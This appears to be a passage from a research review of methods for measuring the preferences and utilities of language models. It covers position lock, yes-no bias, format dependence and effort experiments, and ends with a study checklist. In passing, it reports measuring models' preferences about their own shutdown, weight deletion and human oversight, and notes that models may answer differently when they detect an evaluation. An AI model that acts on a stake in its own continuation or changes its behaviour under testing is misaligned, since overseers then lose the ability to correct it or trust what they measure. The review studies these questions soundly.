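The gap between −196 and −897 has a similar weakness. Splitting the same data into rounds does not change the final posterior under exact Bayesian updating, so the gap must come from a difference in the amount of data or from the approximation. The comparison with the true reward is much better evidence, but an investigator can make it only if they already know the objective.

### Costs fitted to medical decisions

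*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* tests language models on diagnosis in four medical domains. The researchers elicit a model's probability p that a patient has a condition, and separately ask the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Diagnosing has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, ruling out p·c_FN and deferring c_D, where c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. The researchers fit a logit model to the decisions with β fixed at 1 and interpret only the ratios of the costs.

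The researchers also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each model's decisions matched the best action under its reported costs and under the fitted costs. For the last column, they added the model's earlier estimate of p to the prompt and refitted the costs.

| Model | Reported costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, with p in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
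| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models often gave a higher cost for a false negative than the cost that fit their decisions. The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match those decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which any low cost of deferring can easily match. Still, these two factors can't easily explain a gap of 58 percentage points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

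Adding each model's own estimate of p to the prompt made the models more decisive and raised the fitted cost of deferring. An expected-utility agent that already held this belief would not change its decisions when reminded of it. So either the models did not base their original decisions on the elicited probability, or the fitted costs describe only their response to one prompt. Random errors in the elicited probabilities are an unlikely explanation, because adding about 10% noise changed the median cost ratios by at most 2.5%.

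The researchers then told the models which costs to use. The fitted ratios usually moved towards the stated costs, but some fell short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. The researchers also predicted how much each prompt would help. These predictions correlated at 0.56 with the actual gains when they assumed that the model adopted the stated costs exactly, and at 0.91 when they refitted the costs to its new decisions. When they gave the models the true probabilities instead, predictions that kept the old costs correlated at −0.26 with the gains. Refitting the costs raised this to 0.75, so a prompt meant to correct the model's beliefs had also changed its apparent preferences.

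### Position lock

A language model in *position lock* returns the same answer letter regardless of what the options are. Researchers usually guard against a preference for one letter by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Won, Jang and Kim (2026) point out in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* that this averaging makes a locked model look indifferent between the options.

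Let u be the utility difference between options x and y, b the pull towards the letter A, and g(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). The model picks x with probability g(u + b) when x is option A and g(u − b) when x is option B, so

average P(x) = ½[g(u + b) + g(u − b)] → ½(1 + 0) = ½ as b grows, whatever u is.

With u = 1, as in query A, and b = 5, the two probabilities are 0.998 and 0.018, which average 0.508. An investigator who fitted a logit model to this average would estimate u at 0.03. Averaging the two log odds, 6 and −4, instead gives the correct value of 1, and half their difference gives b. But because the model almost always returns A, estimating u to a given precision takes about 45 times as many answers as it would without the pull.

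Won and colleagues gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each 40 times, with the options in one order for half the runs and reversed for the other half. They calculated an extremity index, the average of 2|P − 0.5| over the dilemmas, which is 1 for a model that always picks the same side of each dilemma and 0 for one that splits evenly on every dilemma. They counted a dilemma as locked if the model chose the same letter most of the time in both orders.

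| Model | Extremity index | Locked dilemmas, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

The correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas is −0.986. As Won and colleagues acknowledge, this follows largely from the definitions, because a locked dilemma has P near 0.5 and adds almost nothing to the index. The individual counts are more informative. Opus had an extremity of 0.62 on the seven dilemmas where it did not lock, and Sonnet had an extremity of 0.87 on the nine where it did not, so neither model was as neutral as its overall score suggests.

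Some locks could be due to chance. If a model is indifferent and answers at random, each letter has a 41.2% chance of winning a majority of 20 answers, and the remaining cases are ties. The same letter then wins in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or in about 6 of 18 dilemmas. The counts for DeepSeek and Opus are well above that, but Sonnet's nine could be chance (p ≈ 0.12). The full split between the letters is better evidence than the majority. For example, Opus answered B all 40 times on one dilemma, which has a probability of less than one in a trillion if the answers are random.

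Position lock also depended on the interface and on whether reasoning was enabled. Opus locked on 11 dilemmas through a command-line client, on seven through the developer interface and on four with reasoning enabled. Enabling reasoning reduced DeepSeek's count from 18 to four. Through the developer interface, Opus also refused to choose 10.3% of the time. Adding a system prompt typical of AI agents eliminated the refusals and changed Opus's choice probabilities by 0.17 on average.

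### Is a locked answer a sign of indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the same behaviour differently. They argue that a model that always picks A is indifferent between the options but forced by the prompt to choose. GPT-4o answered A in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It chose the money in both orders when they raised the amount to $10,000, and the car in both orders when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging over orders also made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices better across many models.

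The improved predictions don't establish that the model was indifferent, because averaging would remove the effect of a letter bias either way. The car example is stronger evidence. In the model with u and b, the letter determines the choice whenever the utility difference is smaller than the letter bias, so a lock shows only that |u| is less than |b|. For GPT-4o, changing the amount of money overcame the bias, so the lock does indicate that $3,000 and a car are fairly close in utility. DeepSeek locked on all 18 dilemmas, and its answers don't put a similar limit on any utility difference.

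When a model is locked on one letter, an investigator can therefore ask about larger amounts of money. As the amount rises, the model's answer switches at a different point depending on whether the money is option A or option B. The price at which the model is indifferent lies between those two points. This procedure matters especially for studies that select pairs with close utilities, because the model's choice between such pairs most often depends on the letter.

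### Word, position and verdict

If a model answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it, its answers may reflect a bias toward the word "no", a bias toward the position where "no" appears, or a bias against affirming anything. Huang (2026) separates these effects in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, using 1,353,104 calls to ten models in 23 configurations, on 20 moral dilemmas.

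Let p₁ be the probability that the model endorses an action when asked whether it approves, and p₂ the probability when asked whether it opposes. Then p₁ + p₂ − 1 measures the model's stance and p₁ − p₂ measures its bias. Huang calculates the bias once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first. The average of the two is the effect of the word, and half their difference is the effect of position. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning answered "no" almost regardless of the question. Its bias was −0.91, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from position.

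In a yes-or-no question, the word "yes" always comes with the affirmative verdict, so only the sum of their effects is identifiable. Huang separates the two effects by using the neutral labels A and B and varying which one means approval. With these labels, Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for the affirmative verdict (0.04). GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern. Its yes-no bias was only −0.08, but its preference for the affirmative verdict with neutral labels was 0.42, the largest of all 23 configurations. A bias against the word "yes" may cancel this preference in ordinary questions, or the preference may appear only with neutral labels. In either case, reversing the yes-or-no question would not have revealed it.

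The models' stances were more stable than these biases suggest. Huang also asked for ratings in 24 versions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The spread between versions was 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, much smaller than the largest yes-no biases. In a third approach, the models answered in free text and a separate model classified each decision. These classifications had a median correlation of 0.87 with the ratings.

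Huang fits the yes-or-no answers with g((θ ± m)/s), where θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the pull of the format and s is the amount of noise. This is the formula for position lock with θ/s in place of u and m/s in place of b. Because the ratings supply θ independently, the fit can distinguish a model on which the format has little pull from one whose stance on these dilemmas is too strong for the format to matter.

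### The same outcomes in five formats

Many studies of model preferences use different outcomes, models and questions, so when they disagree it is hard to say why. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models fixed and varied the format. The 15 outcomes concern the model itself, such as shutdown, human oversight and memory between conversations. Eight models answered five times in each of five formats:

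- a forced choice between two outcomes
- a game in which the model collects points at a rising cost, described in numbers
- the same game with the cost described in words
- a request for an exchange rate between outcomes
- a prediction of the model's own next choice

Hung splits the variance of the scores into components. A model's lasting preferences, as far as they differ from those of other models, appear in the component for combinations of model and outcome, which was 0.0279. The component that also depends on the format was 0.1963, and the variance between repeats was 0.3279. The *generalisability coefficient* is the share of the variance in a model's average scores that a new set of formats and repeats would reproduce. For five formats and five repeats it is

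0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) = 0.348.

Reliability is 0.051 for one format asked once. Doubling the repeats would raise reliability from 0.348 to only 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 formats.

Most of the variance that distinguishes one model from another (87.6%) depended on the format. In simulated data with no format effect, the same method gave an average of 28% and never more than 44%, so noise in the scores alone does not explain the result.

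The formats agreed only when they were nearly the same. Averaged over models, the forced choices correlated at 0.99 with the models' predictions of their own choices, and the two games correlated at 0.86 with each other. But the forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the game that used numbers and at −0.29 with the game that used words. This fits with the robustness checks by Mazeika and colleagues, who tested variations on the forced choice and found that GPT-4o's utilities barely changed across seven languages, several sets of labels and different phrasings.

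A low coefficient can also mean that the models have similar preferences. If all of them truly ranked the outcomes the same way, the first component and the coefficient would both be zero, however good the formats were. In Hung's data, though, the shared ranking also depended on the format. Differences between outcomes that held across models and formats made up 17.9% of the total variance, while those that changed with the format made up 29.7%.

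Only human oversight had a coefficient above 0.80, at 0.894. For four outcomes, including the deletion of the model's weights and the loss of memory, the study found no lasting difference between models. These figures come from only five models, because the data for Claude, Llama and Hermes had too many gaps. The wording of one end of the verbal game was also new, and Hung cannot completely rule out that an error there caused the negative correlation.

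### Letting the model decline to choose

A forced choice produces a ranking even if the model has no firm preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) gave 24 models the additional options "Equal Preference" and "Depends". They compared each model's *stated* ranking of 16 values, based on direct questions about pairs of values, with its *revealed* ranking, based on its choices in 3,000 dilemmas where the values conflict.

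On the direct questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. Dropping these answers made the stated rankings better predictors of the forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama-3.1-405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because too few decisive answers remained to form a stable ranking.

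The models may still have preferences in those dilemmas. "Depends" may mean that the description leaves out something relevant, and a model that gives this answer may still choose consistently when it has to. An investigator can apply the test for the independence of irrelevant alternatives here. If adding the neutral answer changes the odds between the other two, the forced choices reflect something other than the preferences the model expresses when it isn't forced to choose.

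### Utilities and effort

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether fitted utilities predict what models do outside the choice task. They fitted Thurstone utilities for seven models in four domains, such as countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in every case.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. Each prompt included a promise that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In each of 8,400 pairs of texts, the promised outcome for one text came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the outcome for the other came from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the promises.

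The texts written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%), and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect. The models could do better when the prompt directly asked them to make an effort. Those texts won 76.8% of comparisons with texts from the same prompt without the request, and the effect was clear in 25 of the 28 combinations. The content of the promise could also matter, since texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts that had no sponsor.

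Even an agent that valued these outcomes might show little effect if it thought that effort would hardly change its chance of winning. Suppose a model either tries hard or doesn't, and tries hard half the time for the low-utility outcome. Suppose the other outcome is worth 3 units more, so the model would pick it 95% of the time in a forced choice. If the model believes that trying hard adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning, the better outcome adds only 0.3 units to the value of trying hard, and the model does so 57% of the time. If trying hard wins 76.8% of comparisons against not trying hard, the texts for the preferred outcome should win 52% overall, which is inside the interval. If the model believed that effort completely determined the result, those texts should win 62%, which is outside the interval.

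The experiment therefore rules out a strong link between these utilities and effort, but not a weak one. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' measured preferences did predict their donation advice and which requests they refused, but the results for task performance were mixed or null.

### A checklist for running or judging a study

1. Record the model version, the client, the system prompt and the reasoning setting, and keep every raw reply. Won and colleagues found that an early version of their software had read a choice into 26 replies in which Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer, such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". This created a position lock that did not exist.

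2. Include order and label terms in the fit. With two options, write the log odds of answering A as θ·(x_A − x_B) + b, show every query in both orders, and report b along with the weights. If the model locks on some queries and not on others, one value of b will not fit them all. Yes-or-no questions need separate terms for the word and the verdict, and a second set of labels to tell them apart.

3. Check the rank of the design matrix before asking anything, with the extra terms included. Query A gives the row (1, 0, 1) when the new plan is option A and (−1, 0, 1) when it is option B, so asking it in both orders identifies b. If the new plan is always option A, queries A and B alone give two equations for three unknowns.

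4. Repeat each query in each order, and report how often the letter stays the same, next to the rate expected by chance. Ten answers at a probability of one half have a standard error of 0.16, so small utility differences need many more. At temperature zero, vary the wording instead.

5. Hold out some queries, including close pairs and kinds of query that the fit did not use. When utilities are widely spread, most pairs are easy and a high overall accuracy is not surprising. Compare predicted probabilities with observed frequencies as well as counting correct predictions.

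6. Run part of the study with a neutral answer available, and report refusals. In Hung's study, 92.3% of replies to the verbal game were usable but only 71.9% of replies to the exchange-rate question, so the choice of format also affects which preferences are missing from the data.

7. Measure the same outcomes in a second format that works differently. Rewording a forced choice is not enough. If the two formats rank the outcomes differently, any claim about what the model prefers should name the format.

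8. Test a prediction about behaviour outside the choice task. Include a condition that is known to change the behaviour, as the appeal for effort did, and calculate in advance how large an effect the fitted utilities imply. The test should resemble ordinary use as closely as possible, since a model may answer differently when it detects an evaluation.
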